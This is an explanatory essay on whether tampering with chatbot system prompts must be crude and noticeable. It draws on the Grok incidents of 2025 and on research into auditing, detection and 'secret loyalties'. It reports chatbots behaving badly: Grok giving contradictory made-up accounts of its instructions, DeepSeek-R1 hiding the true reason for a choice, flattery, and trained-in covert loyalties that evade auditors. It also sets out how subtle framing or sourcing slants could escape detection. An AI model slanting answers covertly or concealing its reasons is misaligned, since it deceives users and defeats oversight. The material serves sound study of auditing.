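# Whether system-prompt manipulation of language models is inherently crude and conspicuous

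## What a system prompt is, and what it would mean for tampering to show

A system prompt is text that an AI company, or a business building on the company's model, places before every conversation with a chatbot. Users usually don't see it. It specifies which product the model is part of, which tools it has, what tone to take and which requests to refuse, and it applies throughout the conversation. Companies write system prompts in ordinary language, and some are very long. The prompt for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, ran to 17,000 words in May 2025, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and many of its lines were added to fix problems that appeared after release.

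That same month, an unauthorized edit to the prompt of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made it bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers on unrelated topics. The episode raised the question of whether such tampering must always show.

### How an edit reaches every answer

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In a chat product, that text is a sequence of messages labelled by role. The system message usually comes first, followed by the user's messages and the model's earlier replies (*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, 2026). Training teaches the model to favor the system message when it conflicts with the user's request.

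Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, writes each step of generating a reply as a conditional probability, P(next token | context, reply so far), which is determined by the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. The system prompt is part of the context, so editing it can change the probability of every token in every later reply without changing the weights. In an example from *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025), the system prompt asks for healthy recipes, the user types only "What should I cook?", and the model replies with healthy recipes. Nothing in the reply shows the hidden instruction's influence.

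An edit to a system prompt also takes effect quickly. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that staff changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday began restoring the previous model. The restoration took about 24 hours, even though the company already had that model. Training new behavior into a model often takes weeks or months.

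An edit to a system prompt affects everyone who gets that version of the prompt, but nobody else. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps start every conversation with a system prompt, but updates to it do not apply to the API, which other businesses use to access the model. Chats with web search turned on get different versions. A researcher who tests the model through the API could therefore miss an edit to the apps' prompt. An instruction also does not always do what its author wanted. Tech Policy Press says system prompts give weak guarantees, because the same instruction can produce different results depending on its phrasing, the length of the context and the other safeguards around it.

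### Who can edit it, and at what cost

Several parties may write instructions for one conversation. The model's developer writes the first layer, a business that deploys the model can add a second, and the user types a request below both. Neumann and colleagues point out that each party sees only its own contribution, so the user sees neither of the other layers. The relevant insider is someone at the AI company who can change the system prompt, with or without permission.

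Fortune (2025) reported that in early 2025 a single xAI employee changed Grok's system prompt to make it ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Company cofounder Igor Babuschkin said the employee did this "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". After the May incident, Newsday reported, xAI said that someone had circumvented its existing code review, and it promised checks to prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review. How many people could make such a change alone depends on such controls, which differ between companies and which outsiders mostly cannot verify.

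Anyone who does have access can edit the prompt easily, without a computing cluster or training data, and can undo the change in a minute. Other ways of altering a model take more work. When Anthropic built a demonstration version of Claude that was obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge, its researchers first had to find the parts of the network that represent the bridge and then amplify them. *Make The Prompt Public*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, calls the prompt the easiest place for a rogue employee to bias a model. It adds that a company with a patient plan to manipulate opinion could introduce the bias more subtly through training. If that is right, people in a hurry tend to choose the prompt, and the recorded cases of prompt tampering would look crude even if nothing about the method made them so.

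Routine editing also makes tampering harder to notice, because an unwelcome line is then one change among several. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) traced the public history of one Grok prompt through a week of July 2025 and found that on three separate days xAI added and deleted lines about political incorrectness, humor and independence from Musk's stated beliefs.

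### Crude in itself, conspicuous to somebody

"Crude" describes the instruction and its effects on the answers, such as a blunt order that makes the model bring up its subject in conversations about something else. "Conspicuous" describes how noticeable those effects are to a person reading the answers, so it depends on who is reading. Manipulation can have one property without the other. The instruction about Musk, Trump and misinformation was very blunt, but users of X pointed to the line itself, in a prompt that xAI had left public. If the prompt had been hidden, they would have had only the answers to go on.

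A single user in a single conversation has the least evidence to judge by. This user may well know that hidden prompts exist. Of the 109 people whom Neumann and colleagues surveyed in the 2026 study, 43.1% knew of them, another 45% suspected something of the kind and 11.9% were fully unaware. But knowing that a prompt exists doesn't tell the user what it currently contains. The user will notice if the answer to a baseball question turns to South African politics, but a slight slant in an answer about South African politics is harder to detect because there is no second answer on the screen to compare it with.

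Many users comparing answers are better placed to notice tampering than one user alone. The US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on September 29, 2026, and at first it contradicted some of President Trump's claims, including one about the 2020 election. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reported that by October 1 it had stopped addressing certain political questions. Anyone who had kept the early answers could see the change but only speculate about its cause. Comparison is harder when chatbots tailor answers to what they remember of each user, because two people may then get different answers without any tampering. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit that a Princeton research center designed around this problem. In it, 160 American ChatGPT users put the same election questions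 to their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Repeating each condition helps separate the effect of memory from the ordinary variation between replies.

An outside auditor compares a model's answers deliberately. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) describes a procedure in which the auditor picks a sensitive topic, writes a set of questions about it and collects answers as a baseline. Later the auditor asks the same questions again and runs a statistical test for whether the two batches differ by more than chance would explain. If the prompt was already slanted when the auditor collected the baseline, and nobody has changed it since, the two batches will match and the test will miss the slant.

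*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) ranks systematic political bias as the least worrying way to subvert a model, because standard evaluations detect it fairly readily. Banerjee and Aarne are considering poisoned training data, which produces a bias that is already present when the developer tests the model before release. An insider can edit a system prompt after those tests, so their reasoning applies to prompt edits only where somebody keeps testing the live product.

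A colleague who reads the prompt can spot a blunt order without sampling the model's outputs, provided they reach the relevant line in a very long document. A mild-sounding line is harder to judge, because its wording shows what the author intended but does not establish what the model will do with it. When a company publishes its prompt, outsiders can do some of the same checking, but only on the published version.

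### Four ways to slant one answer

Suppose a city proposes a rule requiring owners of short-term rentals to register them, pay a fee and pass a fire inspection. A resident asks a chatbot what the rule would do. Each answer below leans against the rule.

| Kind of slant | What the answer does | What a reader would need to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| False assertion | States that the rule bans short-term rentals | The text of the rule |
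| Omission | Explains the fee and the paperwork and leaves out the fire inspection | Prior knowledge that the rule includes one |
| Framing | Mentions all three, but opens with the cost, comes back to it and gives the inspection half a sentence | A second answer with a different emphasis |
| Sourcing | Reports accurately what the owners' association has published and never consults the fire department | The list of sources, and some idea of who else has written on the matter |

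A fact-checker working sentence by sentence would catch only false assertions. Omission and framing overlap, and "framing bias" covers both. It is a slant produced by what an answer stresses, omits or puts first. "Sourcing bias" is a slant produced by which sources the model searches, treats as reliable, cites or ignores.

Camargo also takes regulation as the example. One account of a rule can focus on consumer protection and accountability, another on compliance costs and lost flexibility, and both are defensible on the facts. A company that wanted to favor the second account could make it somewhat likelier and the first somewhat rarer, without forbidding the first. Forbidding it would mean setting its probability to zero, which creates a hard limit that a persistent user can run into and recognize, whereas a smaller shift in probability creates no such limit.

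There is also no agreed neutral answer to the rental question, and models have leanings that no insider put there through a prompt. Evidence of tampering therefore has to show a shift from a baseline, because an answer that merely seems unbalanced would prove little.

### Noticing, being moved and finding the cause

A resident who reads the slanted answer may notice the slant, may think worse of the rule, and may work out that somebody edited a system prompt, but none of these guarantees another. Drawing on decades of research into framing, Kröger and Barkett note that shifts in emphasis can affect people's judgment even when they are too slight for people to recognize. Conversely, readers sometimes spot the slant and discount it.

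Finding the cause is the hardest of the three, as the flattery episode of April 2025 shows. Many people noticed that ChatGPT had begun to flatter users excessively. The programmer Simon Willison obtained the system prompts from before and after the fix, but still misidentified the cause. In *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, Willison (2025) blamed a line that told the model to match the user's "vibe". OpenAI then confirmed that the line was not the cause, and Willison added a correction. In its early assessment, OpenAI pointed to changes in training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

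A model may favor a viewpoint without any instruction to do so. In July 2025, Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, would search for what Musk or xAI had said. In a statement quoted by Willison, xAI explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI, but knew xAI had built it and tried to align itself with the company. xAI changed the system prompt to correct this behavior.

Asking the model for its reasons is not a reliable way to detect tampering either. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test in which a system prompt made DeepSeek-R1 leave Abraham Lincoln out of a ranking. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Lincoln traditionally belonged in the top five and that it had to skip him, but it presented the choice to the user as a historian's selection of criteria.

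Camargo gives a general argument that outputs alone cannot identify their cause. Let P be the probabilities that a model assigns to the next token and Q the probabilities that someone wants users to get instead, where Q uses only tokens that P already allows. Adding log(Q/P) to the model's internal score for each token makes the system produce Q exactly. A different model trained to produce Q, with its scores unaltered, would look identical from outside. The proof concerns direct changes to the scores, and a prompt gives less precise control over the probabilities. But auditors face the same difficulty in practice, because they can show that answers have shifted without showing whether a prompt, a new model or a change in web search shifted them. Someone who tampered with a prompt could therefore easily deny it, even if the shift was easy to see.

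### What "inherently" commits one to

On one view, an instruction strong enough to bias a model's answers on one subject will also affect its answers on other subjects, making the tampering noticeable. On another, the known cases were discovered because they were clumsy, and a skilled insider could bias framing or sourcing without users noticing. Platformer combined elements of both views in May 2025, judging that Grok's irrelevant answers had all but ensured discovery and assuming that later attempts would be subtler and more relevant to the question asked.

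Adding the word "inherently" makes the first view much stronger. It becomes the view that prompt tampering cannot be inconspicuous, which one well-documented case of inconspicuous tampering would refute. Such a case is hard to find in real use, because tampering that nobody discovers is never documented. Users would have to miss the tampering while somebody else knew about it, such as an auditor, a colleague, or an experimenter who wrote the prompt and then watched whether anyone noticed. Even then, it could still be true that tampering usually shows, or that an auditor with a good baseline would notice it even if the person asking about rental rules would not.

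## The case that prompt tampering gives itself away

When an insider edits a system prompt to change a chatbot's answers on one political subject, the instruction is also present in conversations about tax forms and cakes. Only its wording confines it to its subject, and the model has to apply that wording correctly in millions of conversations that the insider will never read. If the model makes a mistake in even a small share of them, some users will see something strange and post it. Even an edit meant to be discreet would then be discovered quickly. Most of the premises of this argument come from people who were explaining Grok's failures in 2025, and most of the evidence comes from those same failures.

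### Why one slip should be enough

Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still only predicting the next word. Mark Riedl, director of Georgia Tech's School of Interactive Computing, said in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* that models can react unpredictably to hidden instructions, especially ones that contradict other instructions from the platform or the user. A partisan edit is likely to create such a contradiction if the chatbot's maker has also told it to be truthful and neutral. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, warned in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) that a single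 sentence can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds.

None of these remarks shows how often a model misapplies an instruction, which has to be measured by experiment. A system that predicts one word at a time can still follow instructions closely, and Hall was explaining toxic replies rather than covert persuasion.

xAI's own statements support the premise about observers. In July 2025, while deleting antisemitic posts by Grok, the company said that "thanks to the millions of users on X" it could quickly identify problems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). In February, Babuschkin had similarly said that xAI reverted the instruction on Musk, Trump and misinformation "as soon as it was pointed out by the users".

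A large number of users can make a public report likely even if a tampered prompt rarely misfires. Let p be the share of answers in which the instruction visibly misfires, r the chance that a person who sees such an answer recognizes it as odd and makes it public, and n the number of answers. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least one public report is 1 − (1 − pr)ⁿ. If one answer in 10,000 misfires and users post one in 100 of those, the chance of a public report is about 63% after a million answers and above 99% after five million.

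One report proves little, because chatbots produce strange answers every day for many reasons. Discovery usually requires several people to report the same oddity, or a journalist to reproduce it. This raises the number of answers needed but doesn't change the argument. The value of r matters more. If an instruction changes only the emphasis of answers about its own subject, and hardly anyone recognizes the change, r may be close to zero, and even a very large n would not guarantee discovery.

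Political edits also attract people who have a reason to publicize them. Sam Altman, head of xAI's rival OpenAI, mocked Grok's South Africa replies within a day. DiResta (2025), in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, recalls that Musk had treated Google the same way a year earlier. Google's image generator was producing Black Founding Fathers and a female pope, even for users who had asked for white founders or male popes, apparently because of an effort to stop requests such as "images of lawyers" from returning only men. Musk wrote that he was "glad that Google overplayed their hand", because the excess made the company's bias clear to everyone. DiResta infers only that something intervened between the request and the image, so the cause may not have been a system prompt. Musk's remark still expresses the view that heavy-handed steering is easy to spot.

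Exposure can also make people distrust answers that nobody had found odd. Platformer quotes the writer Max Read, who argued that an AI "we know how to control" deserves the same suspicion as a newspaper or a cable channel. By Read's reasoning, when an insider is caught tampering, the chatbot loses some of the authority that made it worth manipulating.

Hidden prompts can also leak. According to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*, Grok's website exposed the instructions for several of its characters, including one instructed to convince users that conspiracy theories were true. A leak lets outsiders read the instruction itself, so it could reveal an edit that had never produced a strange answer.

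### Grok on May 14, 2025

xAI dated the unauthorized edit to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, May 14. It changed the prompt of the bot that replies when users of X, Musk's social network, tag @grok in a post. Users noticed the odd replies that afternoon, according to CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025). The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, with documenting the pattern first.

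*Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) describes how Grok brought up South Africa in reply to questions on unrelated subjects. When a user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered that it had done so twice since 2020, then abruptly began a paragraph about "white genocide". Another user asked for an explanation of a post by Pope Leo XIV in terms of the video game Fortnite. Grok gave one, then turned to farm attacks and "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song whose title refers to white farmers. Its reply to a question about a baseball pitcher's pay did not mention baseball. When users complained that an answer was off topic, Grok would apologize and immediately return to South Africa.

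Outsiders could reproduce the behavior at will, and CNBC did so from several accounts. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and received a reply about violence against white farmers. Newsday reported that she was struck by how replies to different people made nearly identical points, because chatbot output normally varies widely. She concluded that somebody had "hard-coded" a response and mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended.

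According to xAI's timeline, roughly six hours or more passed between the edit and the first public reports. But Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025), published that Wednesday, mentions screenshots of similar exchanges from "the past few days", which Axios could not immediately verify. If some were genuine, the behavior started earlier than xAI said and took longer to attract attention.

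404 Media reported that the episode lasted a few hours, and the Associated Press report in Newsday dated the fixes to Wednesday. By Thursday morning xAI had removed nearly all of the replies, according to Quartz.

xAI explained itself late on Thursday, nearly two days after the edit. An employee's change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", it said, in violation of its policies and values. Besides the stricter review of prompt changes, it promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised a team working around the clock to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed. Two months later, in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers were still asking which checks the company had actually introduced.

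The episode is an excellent demonstration of many observers at work, but it took place on one of the most exposed chatbots. The @grok bot answers in public posts, so anyone following the conversation can see a strange reply, and a reporter can link to it. In a private chat app, the same reply would reach one person, who would have to recognize it, take a screenshot and persuade others that it was real. There, r is probably much lower.

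The edit was also unpersuasive, because it put the subject into answers on unrelated topics without making Grok take a consistent position on it. In the HBO reply, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical of both narratives", and in the reply about the pope it mentioned that courts had dismissed the genocide claim as a myth. But a reply about a landscape photo leaned the other way, describing distrust of mainstream denials as "warranted".

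### An order obeyed or an order misapplied

Whether the May incident supports this argument depends on how the instruction was worded. If it told Grok to bring up South Africa everywhere, Grok was following a badly written instruction when it mentioned South Africa in answers about baseball, and a better-written one might not have had that effect. If the instruction covered only questions about South Africa, Grok overgeneralized, which supports the claim that a model will apply an instruction beyond its subject whatever the author intends.

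xAI restored the earlier prompt and never published the altered one. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* notes that the company disclosed neither how the employee had changed the model nor who the employee was. That leaves Grok's own explanations and outsiders' guesses. Landymore, in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*, reports the text that Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor, obtained when Grok offered what it presented as its exact instructions. Carrigan (2025) quotes the Guardian's report of a different version.

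| Account of the cause | Where it comes from | What the baseball answers would be |
|---|---|---|
| An order to present the claim as real "even if the query is unrelated" | Grok, to Tufekci (Landymore) | Obedience |
| An order to address the subject "specifically in the context of South Africa" | Grok, to users including Guardian staff (Carrigan) | Probably overgeneralization |
| An order to accept the claim as real, which "overrode" the usual attention to relevance | Grok, to Nolan and Smith | Overgeneralization |
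| A "temporary bug", with no order from xAI | Grok, in a later reply (Quartz) | A malfunction without tampering |
| An order to a separate component that supplies Grok with background on each post | Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta (Landymore) | Either, depending on the order |

Grok's four accounts cannot all be true. Chatbots tend to make things up, and Grok could also search the web, so it may have been assembling a plausible story from the coverage. When CNBC asked whether someone had programmed the behavior, Grok cited X posts and news reports about its own replies. Tufekci warned that the text she had received might be invented. Fraser believed it was, though he thought it described roughly what had happened.

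The replies themselves are better evidence. When a user asked only where the landscape photo was taken, Grok wrote that the question was "likely not tied to South Africa's farm attack debate" and then discussed farm attacks anyway. A model that had mistaken the photo for a South African scene probably wouldn't have written that. The reply fits an instruction to bring up the subject regardless of relevance. But Grok also called farm attacks the "broader topic implied", as if something else in its context had pointed there, which would be expected if Fraser was right about a separate component.

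However, xAI's phrase "a specific response on a political topic" suggests a narrower instruction, since it describes what Grok was supposed to answer and doesn't mention an order to raise the topic unasked. Golbeck also assumed a narrower intention, reading the replies as a canned response that fired too often. Both are weak evidence, because xAI chose its words for a public apology and Golbeck was reasoning from the replies alone. It seems somewhat more likely that Grok was obeying its instructions, but the incident is too poorly documented to show that models inevitably spread a political instruction.

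Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, interpreted the same replies differently when 404 Media asked him to speculate. He said a slower and more complex change to the model's weights would have affected only relevant questions, so the irrelevant replies pointed to a prompt edit rolled out "quickly and haphazardly". Riedl, in the same article, was less sure that irrelevance identifies the method. Extra training can also make a model apply a new pattern too widely, and Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations without any prompt edit. Both men saw signs of haste or poor testing. Their comments suggest that an insider in a hurry will often produce conspicuous results, but that patience and testing would remove much of the cause.

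A better candidate for overgeneralization came a day later. Asked about the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, Grok expressed skepticism about the figure of six million because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". xAI attributed this to the unauthorized change. The Decoder suggested that the edit, which reportedly instructed Grok to distrust mainstream narratives in general, may have led it to apply that attitude to a subject the edit's author never had in mind. However, the official prompt that xAI put on GitHub that Thursday also described Grok as "extremely skeptical" and instructed it not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, so the approved wording could have produced the same answer. The reply was also on topic, and people noticed it because the claim was outrageous.

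### The "MechaHitler" replies of July 2025

The second Grok scandal followed a prompt edit that xAI had authorized and published. On July 4 Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Over that weekend the company added instructions to the public system prompt, including one not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if Grok could substantiate them. Fortune (2025) compared the new prompt with the May version, which had warned Grok against automatically deferring to the media. The new prompt told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.

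On Tuesday, July 8, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted stereotypes about Jewish surnames. Some of these replies came after neo-Nazi accounts goaded it, but in others Grok brought up Nazi themes unprompted, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI deleted the line about political incorrectness the same day.

xAI (2025) later blamed the behavior instead on a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, which accidentally appended old instructions to the ones Grok was meant to follow. Staff noticed the bad replies on Tuesday morning and disabled the bot at about 3:13 p.m., 16 hours after the update. They then ran ablations, experiments that remove or change parts of a system to find out which part causes an effect, and identified three lines. These instructed Grok to tell it like it is without fear of offending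 people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said that together the lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever leanings a thread already contained, including hate speech.

The appended text did not mention Jews or Hitler. Its worst effects appeared when Grok replied to people who were already posting extremist material, because the text told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering. That instruction is harmless when the post is a cat video, so a reviewer would have had to imagine Grok replying to a neo-Nazi to see the danger.

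xAI did have a testing procedure. By its own account it evaluates the underlying model, then tests the complete bot, with its system prompt and tools, against a range of the personas found on X. Tests of the intended configuration could not have caught instructions that were never supposed to be in it. After the failure the company tested its repair by simulating the posts and threads that had set Grok off, which suggests that its earlier tests had not covered them well.

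Publishing the prompt did not prevent the episode either. The new lines in the public prompt were in the news a day before the outburst. Czopek cites a July 7 report in The Verge that xAI had made Grok more "politically incorrect", so outsiders already had part of the text and a fair description of its purpose. However, the three lines that xAI blamed had entered through the surrounding code, and someone checking the current prompt would not have found them.

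It can still be disputed which text caused the outburst. Hall and Mahadevan pointed to the published line, but one of the appended lines also encouraged Grok to disregard political correctness. The timing supports xAI's explanation, because the published line had been live since about Sunday and the outburst came only after Monday night's update. The two texts may also have caused it together. xAI removed both, so outsiders could no longer test them separately on the live bot.

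Nobody has shown that the July incident involved tampering, in the sense of an insider secretly pursuing a political aim. Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, called it "a bug, plain and simple" in a letter to members of Congress that Jewish Insider obtained. The incident is still useful to the argument because it shows that a few bland lines about tone can have effects that whoever wrote them plainly did not want. It supports unpredictability more strongly than the May incident does, because the text of the July prompt change is known.

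The Grok case slightly changes the premise of this argument. Grok was told to reflect the tone of the thread, and it did. This suggests that the problem was less that the model misunderstood its instructions than that people failed to foresee what those instructions would do in public use by millions of people. The argument still holds, since an insider with a political aim faces the same difficulty. But people can improve their foresight by testing, as xAI's staff did once they knew which threads to use, whereas even a careful author could not overcome an incurable vagueness in how models read instructions.

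### Changes that nobody could screenshot

Both Grok scandals produced single replies that looked wrong to anyone who saw them, with no baseline required. Milder cases have been less obliging.

When many people watch a model for signs of tampering, they raise many false alarms as well as true ones. A week after the July outburst, xAI acknowledged two more faults in Grok 4, the newer model. One was that it looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The other, Willison (2025) reported, appeared when users asked Grok for its surname. Because it had none, it searched the web, found the viral meme about its own scandal and answered "MechaHitler". Anyone who saw only that answer could reasonably have suspected a new prompt edit or a relapse, but would have been wrong.

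In a more recent case, from the autumn of 2026, the chatbot on America.gov began avoiding certain political questions. The change became public within days, although the chatbot's answers all stayed on topic. Observers could compare them with its early answers because those had made the news.

The Decoder reported that Grok's answers to the same questions about Musk, Trump and misinformation stayed softer than before even after xAI withdrew its February instruction on the subject. In tests that April, Grok no longer named the two men as major sources of disinformation on X. xAI said that the prompt had not changed, and the cause is still unknown. The Decoder suspected that the company was using other controls, such as further training, and Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for more openness about them. This quieter change affected a politically sensitive answer on a chatbot with millions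 of users, and it came to light because someone asked the old questions again.

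## The case that only the clumsy attempts have been seen

The public knows about Grok's bad prompts because somebody noticed the results. In July 2025, PolitiFact listed three episodes: the February instruction about Musk and misinformation, the South Africa replies in May and the praise of Hitler in July. All three were crude, but an edit that nobody noticed could not have made the list. Because of this selection effect, the known cases don't show that prompt tampering is crude by nature.

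### Counting only the edits that somebody caught

The distortion can be very large. Suppose insiders at various companies make 20 political edits, 10 crude and 10 subtle, and the public has a 95% chance of discovering each crude edit and a 5% chance of discovering each subtle one. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. On average, the public would learn of 9.5 crude edits and 0.5 subtle ones, so about 95% of the known cases would be crude even though half of all the edits were subtle.

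Three known cases that are all crude are only weak evidence that no subtle edits exist. If half of all edits are subtle, the probability that three independent known cases would all be crude is 0.95³, or about 0.86. If there are no subtle edits, the probability is 1. Someone who thought these two hypotheses equally likely beforehand should now give the "no subtle edits" hypothesis a probability of about 54%.

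That result depends heavily on the chance of catching a subtle edit. The table changes only that number.

| Chance of catching a subtle edit | Crude share of known cases | Probability that three known cases are all crude | Updated probability that no subtle edits exist, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.86 | 54% |
| 0.25 | 79% | 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 0.28 | 78% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 0.13 | 89% |

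If people caught subtle edits half the time, three crude cases in a row would be fairly good evidence that subtle ones are rare. The selection argument therefore works only if there are edits that shift a chatbot's answers and that people very seldom catch, not just edits that are harder to spot than crude ones.

The count of three also assumes that the July episode was tampering, which nobody has shown. Without it, the probability in the first row rises to 0.90. The cases also aren't independent, because they all come from one company and one unusually public bot. In July, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) noted in *No, Grok, No* that, by all reports, only the Grok account that posts on X had gone wrong, while the Grok that people use in a private tab had not. We can therefore infer little from these cases about edits to private chat apps.

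Some evidence suggests that a subtle slant is unlikely to be caught. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) studied what they call hidden intentions, covert agendas in a model's answers, and sorted them into ten categories that include political and commercial manipulation. They induced all ten in two small, unmodified models, then tested whether software could pick out the manipulative answers. Classifiers trained on examples did badly when a behavior appeared in a new context, scoring below 0.15 for several categories on a scale where 1 is perfect, and also flagged harmless answers that merely resembled manipulative ones in style. Language models acting as judges either raised a great many false alarms or missed rare manipulations.

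Much of this difficulty comes from how rare slanted answers are. If one answer in 1,000 were slanted, a detector that caught 90% of slanted answers and wrongly flagged 5% of sound ones would raise 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones per 100,000 answers. An auditor would have to read about 56 flagged answers to find one real case. Srivastav and colleagues made the manipulation overt in each answer to give the detectors a fair chance, and they expect subtler behavior to be harder to find. But their detectors had no baseline from before the change, and an outside auditor may well have one.

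### What a careful insider could do differently

The known cases are also a poor test of what a skilled person could achieve. Mowshowitz called the July failure a "Skill Issue" and highly avoidable. One theory at the time blamed a single innocuous line in the prompt. He doubted that the line alone could have caused the failure, but added that "you still really should try such changes out first".

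A careful insider could test an edit privately and withdraw it if it produced strange answers. This would weaken the argument that one visible slip among millions of answers is enough for discovery, because the insider would have removed the most common slips. But rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. To be 95% confident that an instruction misfires in fewer than one answer in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 answers without a misfire, drawn from the kinds of questions that real users ask. A few dozen trial questions would catch an edit like the one in May but miss much rarer failures.

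An insider could also choose the subject carefully. Dave Lee, in a Bloomberg column republished by TechCentral, argued that "correcting" Grok takes "an ugly intervention". A model trained on credible papers about climate change will probably describe the crisis as real and urgent, so an owner who dislikes that answer has to make it feign ignorance. In an exchange quoted by Mowshowitz, the pseudonymous AI commentator roon was asked why a company couldn't just add a hidden prompt to give a model right-wing views. He replied that it could, but the model would become "a clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions", because prompting does not easily override the worldview and taboos ingrained by training.

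Both objections are strong against an insider who wants the model to deny well-established facts or adopt a new political personality. They are weaker where the evidence supports several answers. For example, an account of the short-term rental rule that emphasizes its cost doesn't contradict anything the model has learned. But the insider also achieves less with such a modest slant, which can make one reasonable view seem somewhat better supported than another but can't persuade anyone that an election was stolen.

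Wording can also protect an edit from colleagues' objections. Companies have good reasons to tell their models to be balanced, accurate and careful with sources, so an instruction that reads like ordinary guidance gives a reviewer little to object to. xAI's published July instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, for example, is hard to classify, because one reviewer could read it as sensible caution and another as a political slant.

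Even when a slant is obvious, its cause can be unclear. Just before the worst of the July replies, a user asked Grok whether electing more Democrats would be a bad thing. Grok said yes, citing analyses from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Asked the same about Republicans, it said no. Another user immediately accused xAI of changing the code, while a third pointed out that the published prompts were the same as before. Mowshowitz could not tell whether someone had deliberately steered Grok's sources or Grok had come to rely on a partisan one. A milder slant in on-topic answers like these might have drawn no accusation.

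Kröger and Barkett explain why users can't be expected to do this work themselves. Small shifts in framing are hard to recognize, and a chatbot's answers vary at random, so someone who does see a difference can't easily tell whether it reflects a real change. Reading answers by hand also becomes impractical across many topics. But their statistical test detected most of the slanted prompts they tried, so their case for subtle tampering applies mainly to unaided readers. They also regard it as an open question whether anyone can reliably steer a model to a coherent ideological position, and a confident version of the skill argument depends on this being possible.

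### What those who expect subtler tampering have said

Several commentators treated the South Africa episode as a warning about better-executed attempts. The AI Futures Project found the episode "comical" and was more troubled by the February instruction that shielded Musk. In the near term, it worried about "subtler prompt manipulation", such as a future Grok that guides people toward pro-Musk opinions in ways that seem organic and are hard to pin down. It said that a search engine can disadvantage an idea by making it hard to find, but a chatbot can also talk people out of the idea and into an alternative.

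Platformer also expected later interventions to become more personalized, which would make it harder for users to expose a slant by comparing their answers.

DiResta, who writes about propaganda, argued that generative AI can end up "subtly reframing public discourse", and that people can trust it only if they believe its owners are not quietly steering it on a whim. She wanted companies to publish successive versions of their prompts and to disclose when they adjust a model in response to a news cycle, a regulator or an executive's decision. She thought xAI's promise to publish Grok's prompts might help, or might prove to be "transparency theater" that ended once it embarrassed Musk.

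An insider might accept a small effect per person because the audience is large. Talking Points Memo's *Grok's 'White Genocide' Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized* notes that around 3% of employees click on phishing links, and warns that a chatbot that influenced a similar share of users could do enormous harm. The comparison is loose, since clicking a link takes a second and changing a political view usually takes longer. But it explains why a manipulator would not need the dramatic results that got Grok caught.

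More technical research examines "secret loyalties". *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without operators, auditors or users being told. The actor might be a hostile state or an executive at the AI company. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) distinguishes loyalties that activate only under a narrow trigger from those that lead a model to look for opportunities in every conversation. Researchers have already built models with narrow loyalties, and auditors who could see only the models' answers failed to tell them from ordinary models. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general form.

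These results show that favoritism can escape people who are looking for it. However, the researchers instilled it through training, so the results don't establish that a system prompt can produce favoritism that escapes detection. The agenda's example from a deployed product is Grok 4's tendency to look up Musk's opinions, which xAI called unintended.

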